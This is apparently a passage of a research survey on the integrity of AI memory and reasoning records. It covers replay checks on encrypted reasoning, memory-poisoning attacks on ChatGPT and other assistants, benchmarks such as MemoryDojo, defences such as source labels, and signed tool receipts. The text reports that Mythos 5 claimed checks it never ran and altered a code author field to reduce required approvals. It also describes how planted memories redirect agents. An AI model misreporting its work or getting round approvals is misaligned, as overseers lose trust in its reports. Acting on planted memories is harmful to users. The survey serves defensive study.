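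Both companies now document ties to the preceding conversation, the account and the model, though the rules depend on which model the customer uses. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its technical guide, and OpenAI's current guide describe these checks:

| Tie | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding conversation | On certain newer models, a change to the instructions, tools or earlier messages fails the check | From GPT-6.2, inserting or editing content before the block fails the check |
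| Account | Blocks from four recent models work only in the same account or a linked one | Blocks do not carry over to another organization |
| Model | Each model reads blocks only from certain others | Blocks carry over within a model family, but not to a less capable model |

Anthropic applies the conversation check to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Someone with an older account can therefore still change the history before an Opus 5.5 block and have the block accepted.

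Under OpenAI's conversation check, deleting a whole item from the history does not by itself invalidate the blocks after it if the remaining items are unchanged. A model could then receive reasoning based on a message that no longer appears in the transcript. This makes long conversations easier to shorten, but an overseer reading the shortened version might be unable to tell what the reasoning was based on.

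From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI also checks which end user a block belongs to, if the customer supplies an identifier for that person. If the customer leaves the identifier out of both the original request and the later one, the block passes this check. A company that serves thousands of people through one account gets this protection only if it includes these identifiers in its requests.

The companies present these checks mainly as a defence against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic also cites privacy for its account check, since someone who obtains a leaked transcript should not be able to use the hidden reasoning in it. The checks on conversation and account would also help give overseers better evidence, though neither reason concerns this.

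OpenAI's GPT-5.5-era guide did not list any of these removal checks, even though customers were already getting errors about mismatched organizations. A check's absence from the documentation is therefore weak evidence that the provider does not run it. Green's tests predate the newest models and do not show how well those models' checks work.

### Whether a replayed block has misled an overseer

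No public case shows a replayed block misleading an overseer. In Green's example, a replayed block affected a model, but the overseer was the researcher, who knew where the block had come from.

A replayed record is more likely to mislead the model than the overseer, because the model receives the decrypted text and may treat it as its own earlier thinking. Willison reports that the August paper found models much more likely to follow instructions placed in their reasoning than instructions elsewhere. An overseer might then see an agent take a strange action with nothing in the readable transcript to explain it. Unlike with a false test log, the overseer would not have the relevant record at all.

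An overseer could also wrongly assume that every reasoning block in a saved transcript influenced the answer that follows. When a block fails the account or model check, Anthropic drops it without an error and the model answers without that reasoning, but the block remains in the customer's copy of the conversation. Both companies' responses can list the removed blocks, so customers who want to know what reasoning the model had when it acted need to save that list with the transcript.

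Cleaning up a transcript can leave a similar mismatch. If a customer deletes a password or hostile text from the visible history, an encrypted block written afterwards may still contain it. Anthropic advises customers to remove every block after the first place the deleted material appeared, and to accept that the model will continue without that reasoning.

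## False memories planted in ChatGPT and other assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a shared document could add false facts to ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then treated the document's statements as information about the user, even in conversations that did not include the document.

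Like an old test log, a planted memory can be an authentic, unaltered record, but its content was false from the start. It misleads because the assistant can no longer identify who made the statement.

### How a memory loses its source

Suppose Ann asks her assistant to plan a dinner using an email in which Bob, a guest, mentions that he cannot eat nuts. During that conversation, the model's context contains the email and shows that Bob wrote it. If the assistant saves only "allergic to nuts" in memory, it loses the link to Bob. Weeks later, Ann asks for a cake recipe for herself, and the assistant leaves out the almonds.

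Ann's assistant dropped the author of an email when it shortened the email to three words, and no attacker was involved. An attacker can exploit the same loss of authorship with a document that gets the assistant to store a falsehood. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who explains that the assistant may act on the falsehood weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with."

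MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, traces the weakness to how users control the memory feature. They ask the assistant in ordinary conversation to remember something, and text from an outsider that enters the same conversation can contain the same request.

Abadi and Needham's rule that a message should name any party whose identity matters would help here. A memory that read "Bob's email mentions that Bob cannot eat nuts" would still make sense in a new conversation.

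### Rehberger's reports to OpenAI

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024. The model could save short notes during a conversation, and the software inserted them into the model's context in later conversations. *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, notes that each memory came with a date that was not the date ChatGPT had saved it. Rehberger could not work out what the date meant, so it didn't help in judging a memory's age.

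Rehberger tested three kinds of outside content: a document in a connected online drive, an uploaded image and a web page. All three could plant memories, but web pages worked only some of the time, apparently because OpenAI had already added some protection for browsing. Rehberger planted dozens of false memories in one go, and found that outside content could also delete all of a user's memories.

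The false memories were deliberately absurd, which left no doubt about where they had come from. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes a news report in which the memories described the user as 102 years old, living in the Matrix and insisting that the Earth was flat. A real attacker would presumably choose something the user might not notice. However, ChatGPT displayed a notice when it updated its memory, so an attentive user could have opened the notice and found the false entry.

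OpenAI closed the report in May 2024 as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that outsiders could change data in a user's profile and so affect all future conversations. OpenAI may have seen the problem as a model being too easily manipulated, which is harder to patch than an ordinary software fault. But Rehberger's objection seems right, because the result for the user is much the same as if a stranger had edited the account.

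In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration with a more obvious security consequence. A planted memory made ChatGPT's macOS app leak the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, in that conversation and in later ones. According to Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the fix OpenAI released in September closed the route used to send the data out, but websites and documents could still add memories.

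OpenAI therefore issued a security fix for the leak but not for the false record that caused it. The severity score for the MCP flaw likewise mainly reflected the leak. In a public response quoted in CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT's memory to expose a major security flaw*, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research".

### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI used a separate model, which could not see the user's memories, to read web pages. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from a security company that first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, found that web content could still plant memories, and it lists no fix. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini's long-term memory* describes how Rehberger also planted lasting memories in Gemini, even though Google restricted the assistant's use of sensitive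 tools while it was handling outside content.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that since April 2025 a background process for ChatGPT's memory has drawn on past chats as well as saved notes, and that a more capable version began to reach users in 2026. The process combines many conversations into one picture of the user, so a single statement in memory may now have several sources and be harder to trace.

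The new version also updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. This can keep the assistant from recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who has gone home. But if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the update could replace an outdated plan with a false statement about the past. OpenAI does not explain how the system handles such cases.

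OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory by checking whether ChatGPT carries useful information forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. OpenAI does not list a test of whether a remembered statement came from the user.

This matters more as memory draws on more material, including email inboxes, where other people write much of the text. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

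ChatGPT users can now see some of the information that helped to personalize a reply, such as a past chat, a file or an email. Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces the release note of 5 May 2026 that announced the feature. OpenAI warns that the feature may not show everything that shaped the reply. VentureBeat pointed out that companies could end up with a second, incomplete record that conflicts with their own logs.

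The list of sources also disappears when a user shares a conversation through a link, so an overseer who receives the link sees the answer without the memories behind it. Even when the list is available, it may point to a past chat rather than the original source of a false claim. If ChatGPT read the claim on a web page during that chat, the user has to open the chat and look for the page.

### Fifty attempts by 31 companies

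In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant recommendations in people's assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts to influence the assistants' memories. The attempts came from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries such as finance, health and legal services.

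Most published examples asked the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, and the most aggressive also included whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools promoted as a way for websites to be mentioned more often in AI answers.

The companies hid these requests behind buttons or links that offered something useful, such as a summary of a page. The request then reached the assistant as though the user had made it. Recording the source of each memory might not help here, because the assistant could record the user as the source, which would be accurate given what it received.

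Microsoft measured only attempts. It does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the recommendation or whether any later answer changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. The count is probably low, because the researchers looked at links in email and the same buttons also appear on websites.

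The harms Microsoft describes are hypothetical. In the main example, a finance chief commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation. In another, a small business fails after investing its reserves in cryptocurrency. Microsoft writes "This isn't a thought experiment" after the first example, but its evidence shows only attempts to plant recommendations.

Microsoft advises companies to search their email and chat messages for links that lead to assistants and contain words such as "remember". A match shows that somebody received such a link, and a record of clicks shows that somebody opened it. To find out whether the assistant stored anything, an overseer still has to look at its memory. A planted entry might still be hard to recognize there, because "trusts this company for financial advice" looks like an ordinary preference.

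### ZombieAgent and claims of harm

*ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, describes several weaknesses in ChatGPT, some involving memory. In one demonstration, a shared file planted memories that caused ChatGPT to leak data in later conversations. In another, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. OpenAI had already limited the use of memory together with connected apps, but Radware found the limits incomplete.

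Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and its timeline records a fix by OpenAI on 16 December. The timeline does not specify what the fix changed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI stopped files from planting false memories or, as in 2024, only stopped the leak.

Some accounts of ZombieAgent suggest that attackers had already used it. In a press release, Radware (2026) quotes one of its executives saying that attackers "are already exploiting" the lack of visibility into AI agents. The release's legal notice classes that statement as forward-looking, meaning it concerns future events.

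OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further and states that data theft had already occurred. The entry is labelled "AI generated". Radware's technical post is the better source, and it describes only Radware's own demonstrations.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that contains the memory entry, gives a more cautious rating. MITRE added the entry in September 2025, and the July 2026 edition rates the technique as "Demonstrated", while some other techniques, including the theft of data through an agent's tools, are rated "Realized". PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memories with Prompt Injection*, which reproduces the ATLAS case study, lists Rehberger's ChatGPT case as an "Exercise".

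MITRE's rating fits the public evidence reasonably well. Rehberger, Tenable and Radware showed that planted memories can work, and Microsoft found companies trying to plant them. None of them documents resulting harm to a person or company.

This is only weak evidence that no harm has occurred. Someone who buys the wrong software on an assistant's advice may never suspect a memory from weeks earlier. Even if they found the memory, they would have to show that the assistant would have answered differently without it. Controlled experiments such as MemoryDojo can measure effects on later sessions more directly.

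### Checks on saving and using memories

In June 2026, Microsoft set out its defences for memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot and credited Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror with the reports behind its case study. It published no test results, but its descriptions suggest where gaps might remain:

| Stage | What Microsoft describes | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | A filter removes suspected malicious instructions | A plausible false fact that contains no instruction |
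| Saving | A second check compares each explicit save with what the user wanted | A request the user sent without noticing it |
| Logging | An audit log records when a memory changes | A change that nobody investigates |
| Use | A design principle calls for rechecking relevance, freshness and tampering | False facts that look relevant and recent |

The log matters because memory updates often happen in the background, with no one watching. Microsoft's goal is to trace a memory from the content Copilot read, through what it saved, to the later answers it influenced. For now, it says only that security staff can see that a memory changed and combine that information with their other records.

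Microsoft also sets out five principles for future designs. Software should save a memory only if it reflects what the user wanted and carries a clear record of its origin. Fixed rules outside the model should control who can access memories, because instructions to a model don't reliably prevent access. Software should also check a memory again before each use, keep complete logs for security staff, and let users review, edit and delete what the assistant remembers.

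A record of origin would show Ann's assistant that the nut allergy came from Bob's email. It could then ignore the allergy when she baked for herself, or ask her about it. The fresh check is for memories that have gone out of date. If Bob's doctor later found that he was not allergic, the memory would still name the right person but would no longer be true.

OWASP, an organization that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes the same problem in its top ten for agentic applications as ASI06, *Memory & Context Poisoning*. OWASP (2025) published the list on 9 December 2025, after work by more than 100 contributors. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the guidelines for ASI06, which include scanning new memories before saving them, recording their sources and keeping different users' sessions apart.

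Another guideline is not to automatically save an agent's own output as trusted memory. Suppose a planted memory leads an assistant to recommend a supplier, and the assistant later saves a second memory from that chat, that the user is considering the supplier. The second memory comes from a real conversation with the user, so it looks better supported than the first. Deleting the planted memory would leave the second one in place.

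Users face a similar difficulty when they try to remove information from ChatGPT. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory does not remove the chat. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to remove the information from any files, connected apps or summaries where it appears. A record of each memory's sources would therefore help with removing information as well as with deciding what to believe.

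Saving less of a conversation can reduce the risk, but it also removes evidence. Velida's health-tracking agent saves its written answers and the names of the tools it used, but not the raw results. This prevents hostile text in a tool result from entering the saved history directly. But if the agent misreports a heart rate, the saved conversation contains the wrong number and no original to compare it with. The agent can fetch the data again if the service still has them.

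Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a ready-made check for developers, an open-source program from OWASP that screens everything an agent saves to memory or reads back. Like Microsoft's filter, it would have to recognize a false fact that looks ordinary.

Anthropic instead fixed a flaw in its coding assistant, Claude Code, by giving stored memories less authority. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, credits Cisco's researchers with finding the flaw. Hostile content from one coding project could enter the assistant's memory and affect its work on other projects, even after the computer restarted. Version 2.1.50 removed users' memories from the system prompt, the instructions that the model treats as especially trustworthy.

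This should make it harder for a planted memory to override other instructions. It may do less against a false fact, because an assistant that reads "allergic to nuts" can leave out the almonds without treating the memory as an order.

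## MemoryDojo: measuring how one poisoned tool result affects later sessions

A document can plant a memory in ChatGPT, but that alone does not show how often such a memory will change later work. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark published in November by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, measures this. They add an attacker's instruction to a single tool result, then give the agent ordinary tasks for up to 59 more sessions. The agent carried out the basic form of the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system.

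### From a tool result to a later task

Each session contains one task and runs through a cycle:

1. **Retrieval.** The memory system looks for entries relevant to the new task, and the software places them before the user's request.
2. **Work.** The agent starts with an otherwise empty context, calls tools and answers the user.
3. **Writing.** The software gives the memory system a record of the session, including the tool results. The memory system decides what to keep and in what form.

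The record leaves out the memories retrieved at the start. Otherwise, the system would copy its old memories again after every session.

Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that believes the email might leak one invoice, but if the agent has memory, the system may store the claim as a user preference. Weeks later, when the user asks the agent to send another invoice, the system retrieves the preference and the agent forwards that invoice too. The email is no longer in the context, so someone who reviews only the later session sees an agent that appears to be following the user's wishes.

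The tasks come from AgentDojo, an older benchmark for prompt injection, and cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each domain has its own attacker's goal, such as transferring $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel. The 155 sequences of tasks, which the researchers call trajectories, form three collections:

| Collection | Trajectories | Tasks in each | State of memory at the start |
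|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | 93 | 3–35 | Empty |
| All four domains mixed | 31 | 5–60 | Empty |
| All four domains mixed, after a chat history | 31 | 5–60 | Filled from about 48 harmless conversations |

### What the benchmark counts

The insertion rate is the share of runs in which the memory system stores the instruction, whether word for word, reworded or in part. The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks for which the system retrieves it.

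Yang and colleagues call it persistence when an instruction reaches a later task through the entry the system originally stored, and propagation when it does so through a later entry. Propagation can happen when the agent obeys the instruction and the system then stores an account of what the agent did. In the basic tests, between 18% and 40% of the retrievals that contained the instruction included at least one later entry. Several entries that agree can make the instruction look like an established practice.

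Behavioural reach measures whether the agent actually does what the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues calculate it in two ways:

reach per run = runs with at least one affected later task / all runs

reach per task = affected later tasks / all later tasks

Suppose two memory systems each go through four runs, with ten later tasks in each run. With system X, the instruction affects all ten tasks in one run and none in the others. With system Y, it affects one task in every run.

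| System | Affected runs | Reach per run | Affected tasks | Reach per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 of 4 | 25% | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Y | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 40 | 10% |

System Y looks worse by the first measure and system X by the second. Reach per run is more useful if a single bad payment would be a disaster, while reach per task better reflects the total damage. Longer runs also count for more in reach per task because they contain more tasks.

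### Why the memory systems differ

These are the results for the basic attack in the single-domain runs, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model:

| Memory system | What it stores | Insertion | Retrieval | Reach per task | Reach per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
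| Letta | Core notes that the agent always sees, and a searchable history | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted by a language model | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | Whole sessions and a network of facts | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |

Most of the differences come from how often each system retrieved the instruction. With every system except Mem0, the agent acted on the instruction in just under a quarter of the tasks for which the system retrieved it. A-MEM's reach per task was nearly three times Graphiti's because A-MEM retrieved the instruction nearly three times as often.

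A-MEM searches notes that can contain much of the original session, so it often returns the instruction too. Memora can retrieve a harmless fact and then follow a link to the session it came from, which may contain the instruction. Graphiti also stores whole sessions but returns only short facts about how things relate. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction exactly, but none of the facts it returned mentioned it. Mem0 sometimes lost the instruction earlier, probably when its language model reduced the session to a few facts.

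Letta's two reach figures are almost equal, like system X's. When an instruction took hold in Letta, it seems to have affected most of the remaining tasks, which would make sense if the instruction had entered the core notes that the agent always sees.

Existing chat history greatly changed the results. In mixed-domain runs that began with an empty memory, Letta had the highest reach per task, at 14%. When the same tasks followed about 48 harmless conversations, its reach fell to zero, and its retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core notes. Memora then had the highest reach per task, at only 5%, but the instruction still affected 45% of its runs. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore be a poor guide to how an assistant behaves after months of use.

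Stronger attacks raised reach per task by roughly 2 to 31 percentage points. The results also depended on the agent's model. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved one of these stronger instructions for 38% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 0.3%.

An overseer who checks only the session in which the agent read the poisoned tool result could easily miss the attack. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the basic instruction in that session in 25% of runs, and in at least one later session in 46%. So in at least a fifth of runs, the agent carried out the instruction only in a later session.

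The benchmark compares complete products rather than ways of storing information, so some of the differences between products may come from settings such as the number of items each can return. For example, A-MEM returned up to five notes for each task, while Mem0 returned up to 20 results.

### Why success rates from different studies do not compare

Several other studies in 2026 tested memory poisoning, the planting of false facts or unauthorized instructions in an agent's memory. Their headline rates aren't directly comparable because they count different events.

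*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the systematic study published in June, counts an attack as successful if the agent stores the planted content. This happened in 34% of cases with the agent OpenClaw and 67% with the agent Hermes. For those cases only, the study separately reports how often the stored content influenced a later session. Combining the two rates for each kind of attack gives an average of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes stores information more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw has to search its memory.

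*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases and found that agents gave the attacker's answer to a later question 63% of the time on average. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) planted information through emails and calendar invitations. The agents stored it about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60% of tests.

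| Study | What counts as success | Rate without defences |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | The agent stores the planted content | 34% and 67%, for two agents |
| Gao and colleagues | The agent gives the attacker's answer to a question chosen to trigger it | 63% |
| Torres and colleagues | The planted memory changes the response to a request chosen to trigger it | About 60% |
| Yang and colleagues | The agent pursues the attacker's goal in an ordinary later task | 8–21% of tasks, by memory system |

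MemoryDojo's rates are lower partly because many of its later tasks give the agent little reason to use the planted instruction. The attackers also differ between the studies. Gao and colleagues allow planted content to arrive through the user's own messages or from other agents, and some attackers in the study by Torres and colleagues know about the user's coworkers and projects. Dash and colleagues used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

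A high rate at one stage can also hide a low rate at another. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of planted memories about its tool use, but acted on 60% of such memories when they were relevant to the task and already in its context.

### Planted instructions and false evidence

MemoryDojo tests whether an agent obeys a planted instruction. False evidence, such as the misattributed nut allergy, misleads an agent without instructing it to do anything.

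*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) is the clearest test of false evidence. It used a standard set of questions about a user's past conversations and added 360 short, ordinary exchanges that contained wrong facts, such as an incorrect number of playlists. These false memories made up about 1.2% of the total, and none contained an instruction. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026), six models played an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. Some documents contained false details, such as a false bank account for a supplier, and others contained instructions to send copies of material elsewhere. Without defences, Claude Sonnet 5.5 carried out none of the instructions, but it used 86% of the false details that filled a gap in what the user had told it. This may slightly overstate its resistance to instructions, because it gave empty replies to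 20 of the documents containing them and the test counted these replies as saving nothing. Still, the pattern resembles ReplayBench, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused an injected order but acted on a misplaced result.

The other studies mix the two kinds. Dash and colleagues include false facts and invented accounts of past successes as well as instructions. OpenClaw stored 8% of the false facts, while Hermes stored 65%. Gao and colleagues cover facts, preferences, instructions and task state. Torres and colleagues compare commands with false facts, but group polite requests with the facts. In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, the stored memory is a false statement about the user, but the document that plants it also tries to get the assistant to save it.

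### Filters that check what an agent saves

The filter that Karunanidhi tested caught 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test but none of the 360 false memories. Dash and colleagues found a similar gap with PromptArmor, which uses a language model as a filter. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs and 43% of those without, and adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

Checking a new memory for consistency can work better. In tests by Gao and colleagues, such a check reduced the average attack success rate from 63% to 20%, and a combination of defences reduced it to 11%. With the combination, accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

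The consistency check worked best when one record contained all the harm, cutting the rate from 45% to 5%. The rate was still 23% when the harm was spread over several records that each looked innocent, and 28% when it stayed dormant until a certain situation arose. The check might have caught some of Karunanidhi's false memories, because the correct facts were already in memory. It would be less useful when the user has never mentioned the subject.

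Torres and colleagues had a language model score each candidate memory on questions such as where it came from and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Their strictest policy reduced the share of planted memories stored to 15% with three of the four models, but still admitted 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a second check at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness on the researchers' own test.

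None of these figures comes from an attacker who knew about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues did test such an attacker, against instructions telling the assistant not to save memories from outside content. With the model Kimi-K2.6, one version of these instructions let through 6% of planted memories about the user, but 65% after the attacker adapted to it.

### What source labels achieve and cost

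Labels that record where a memory came from do not require anyone to recognize a falsehood. Motwani compared labels that the model could see with labels that the software also enforced:

| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
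| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The rates are the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. Visible labels were enough for four models, but developers cannot know whether they will work on a model's next version. With enforcement, the software asked the user before letting an untrusted memory determine an action. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half, the rate rose to 15%.

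Enforcement placed a burden on the user even when there was no attack. In each run, the assistant needed 15 genuine facts that had come from outside, and it had to check each one with the user the first time it mattered. The user was therefore involved in 15 of the 105 relevant requests (14%). The number of checks depends on how many outside facts an agent needs, not on how often it uses them. The burden might be greater in a real office, because the simulated user always knew the right answer.

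Some models interrupted the user more often when they could see trust labels but nothing enforced them. The software merged memories on the same subject and gave the merged memory the least trusted label among them. If the user confirmed a supplier's account, a later merge could label that answer untrusted, and a cautious model would ask again. With Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already provided. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate prevented this.

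Labels also made it possible to remove planted items. When Motwani withdrew the documents behind these items, 67% to 93% of them remained in the systems without labels, because nothing linked them to their source. None remained in the labelled systems. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories disappeared as well.

### Why ranking by trust can hide the right answer

Software can also use source labels to rank memories when it retrieves them. Karunanidhi tested a product from his own company that adds up a memory's similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of its source. In simplified form:

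score = (s × similarity) + (t × trust)

The weights s and t determine how much similarity and trust count, respectively. Trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. A trusted memory therefore ranks above an untrusted one only if the untrusted memory's advantage in similarity is less than 0.7 × t / s.

With the product's normal settings, this limit was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, which was above the limit, so the defence made no detectable difference. With more weight on trust, the limit rose to 0.7 × 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.544, and accuracy under attack recovered from 30% to 48%.

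But the new weights also shut out genuine information from untrusted sources. When Karunanidhi removed the false memories and labelled the memories containing the true answers as untrusted, the system retrieved none of those memories and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories may be untrusted, without penalizing their scores, but has not built this.

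*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports much smaller drawbacks to using defences. With no attack, none of four defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, and using all four together increased the text processed by 4.5%. However, the study's source check never blocked anything, so the result does not show what happens when a defence blocks a fact that the agent needs.

### Contamination without an attacker

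Memory can mislead an agent even when nobody has poisoned it. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents on the histories of real software projects. It identified 115 failures with five memory systems on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The agents tended to follow a remembered solution without checking whether it suited the new task. They often found the right files but then applied an old fix that did not fit.

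A memory can accurately describe how an agent fixed one fault and still mislead the agent when it tries to fix another. Such a memory is closer to replayed evidence than a planted falsehood is. It contains nothing hostile or false for a filter to catch, and a source label would correctly show that it came from the agent's own work.

Summarizing memories can make the problem worse by removing the conditions under which a lesson applies. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared a memory built up over 15 simulated science tasks with one created separately for each task. The shared memory accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast. Recording the original task with each lesson would preserve some of those conditions, but the agent would still have to judge whether a new task was similar enough for the lesson to apply.

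Agents can also store their own mistakes. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that Alice graduated in 2012 but records 2015. The wrong date is just as relevant and recent as the right one would have been, so a system that keeps whatever looks useful will keep it. The proposed remedy is to compare each new memory with its source text before saving it, while that text is still available.

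Labelling notes as the agent's own may not help much here. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) argues that a label improves results only if it is related to whether the memory is true. An agent's notes are about as reliable as the information it had when it wrote them, so knowing who wrote them is little help in judging whether they are true.

In a shared memory, one user's records can appear in another user's session, much as tool results did in the MCP flaw. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which a search across all users' memories returned other users' entries. Separate stores prevented this, as did filtering by owner or checking each entry's owner before the agent saw it.

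Deleting a bad memory only partly undoes its effects. *StateWise* (2026) changed one stored record in each of 150 cases and kept everything else the same. The error made agents less likely to complete the task and more likely to act unsafely. Removing the record reduced unsafe actions but did little to restore task completion, because agents still lacked the correct information.

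## Tool receipts: tying an agent's claims to the calls that support them

The software that runs an agent's tools can sign a receipt for each call, so an overseer can check the agent's claims without relying on the agent's account. Source labels, by contrast, help the agent judge what it remembers.

### Checks that Claude Mythos 5 had not run

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released to selected partners in June, includes three cases in which the model reported more than it had checked. The model called a software release healthy without enough evidence, claimed to have tested some work end to end when it had not, and reported a security flaw from a test it never ran.

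*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blogger's summary of the system card, gives the details. Six minutes after the release, Mythos 5 reported no errors, but it had looked for only one type. The fault had affected about a million requests, but Mythos 5 later estimated 37,000 to 54,000. It also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes earlier. In the "end-to-end" case, it had run several checks without executing the program, which failed as soon as the user ran it. The security finding came from a session in which nothing had happened. Mythos 5 conceded that "the truth is we never looked" when the user questioned it.

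None of these cases involves a record from another session. The closest to a replay comes from a session that Anthropic chose as typical of the model's work. Mythos 5 described a code change as "verified by tonight's run", but the run was stale evidence because the code had changed since. The early alert is a small example of misbinding, since it was genuine but belonged to an earlier event.

The cases come from 886 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used a nearly finished version of the model. Claude screened the sessions and found 16 cases where work was wrongly described as done or verified, and 41 where guesses were stated as fact. The true numbers may be higher, because Claude could miss a plausible false claim as easily as a person could. This kind of misreporting seems to be getting rarer. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a separate test in the system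 card found dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In another session, Mythos 5 changed the recorded author of its code to the user, which would have cut the number of approvals it needed from two to one. A permission check stopped it. The agent could write to the author field, unlike a receipt.

### How the runtime signs a call

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposed a receipt design in March. It depends on the runtime, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls:

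1. The model requests a tool call.
2. The runtime runs the tool, then creates and signs a receipt.
3. The runtime gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's ID, but not the signing key.
4. The model answers the user. It labels each factual claim by type and cites the receipt that supports it.
5. A verifier compares the claims with the session's ledger, which holds one receipt for every tool call. The user then sees the answer with a trust rating.

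Each receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few key facts such as a sender's name, and the time. The signature is:

signature = HMAC(K, ID ‖ tool name ‖ input hash ‖ output hash ‖ time)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a check value from data and a secret key, K. The model doesn't have K, so it cannot make a valid receipt for a call that never took place.

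The verifier's test depends on the type of claim. Basu adapted the types from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. If the agent reports a tool's output directly, the verifier compares the numbers and facts with the receipt. If the agent draws an inference, such as "Alice seems worried", the verifier checks only that the underlying facts exist. If the agent claims to have found nothing, the receipt must show zero results.

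The zero-knowledge proofs in the title cryptographically prove that a particular model produced an answer. Basu objects that they take minutes per query and would not expose an invented result, because a model can invent one while running exactly as designed.

### A valid claim, an altered number and yesterday's receipt

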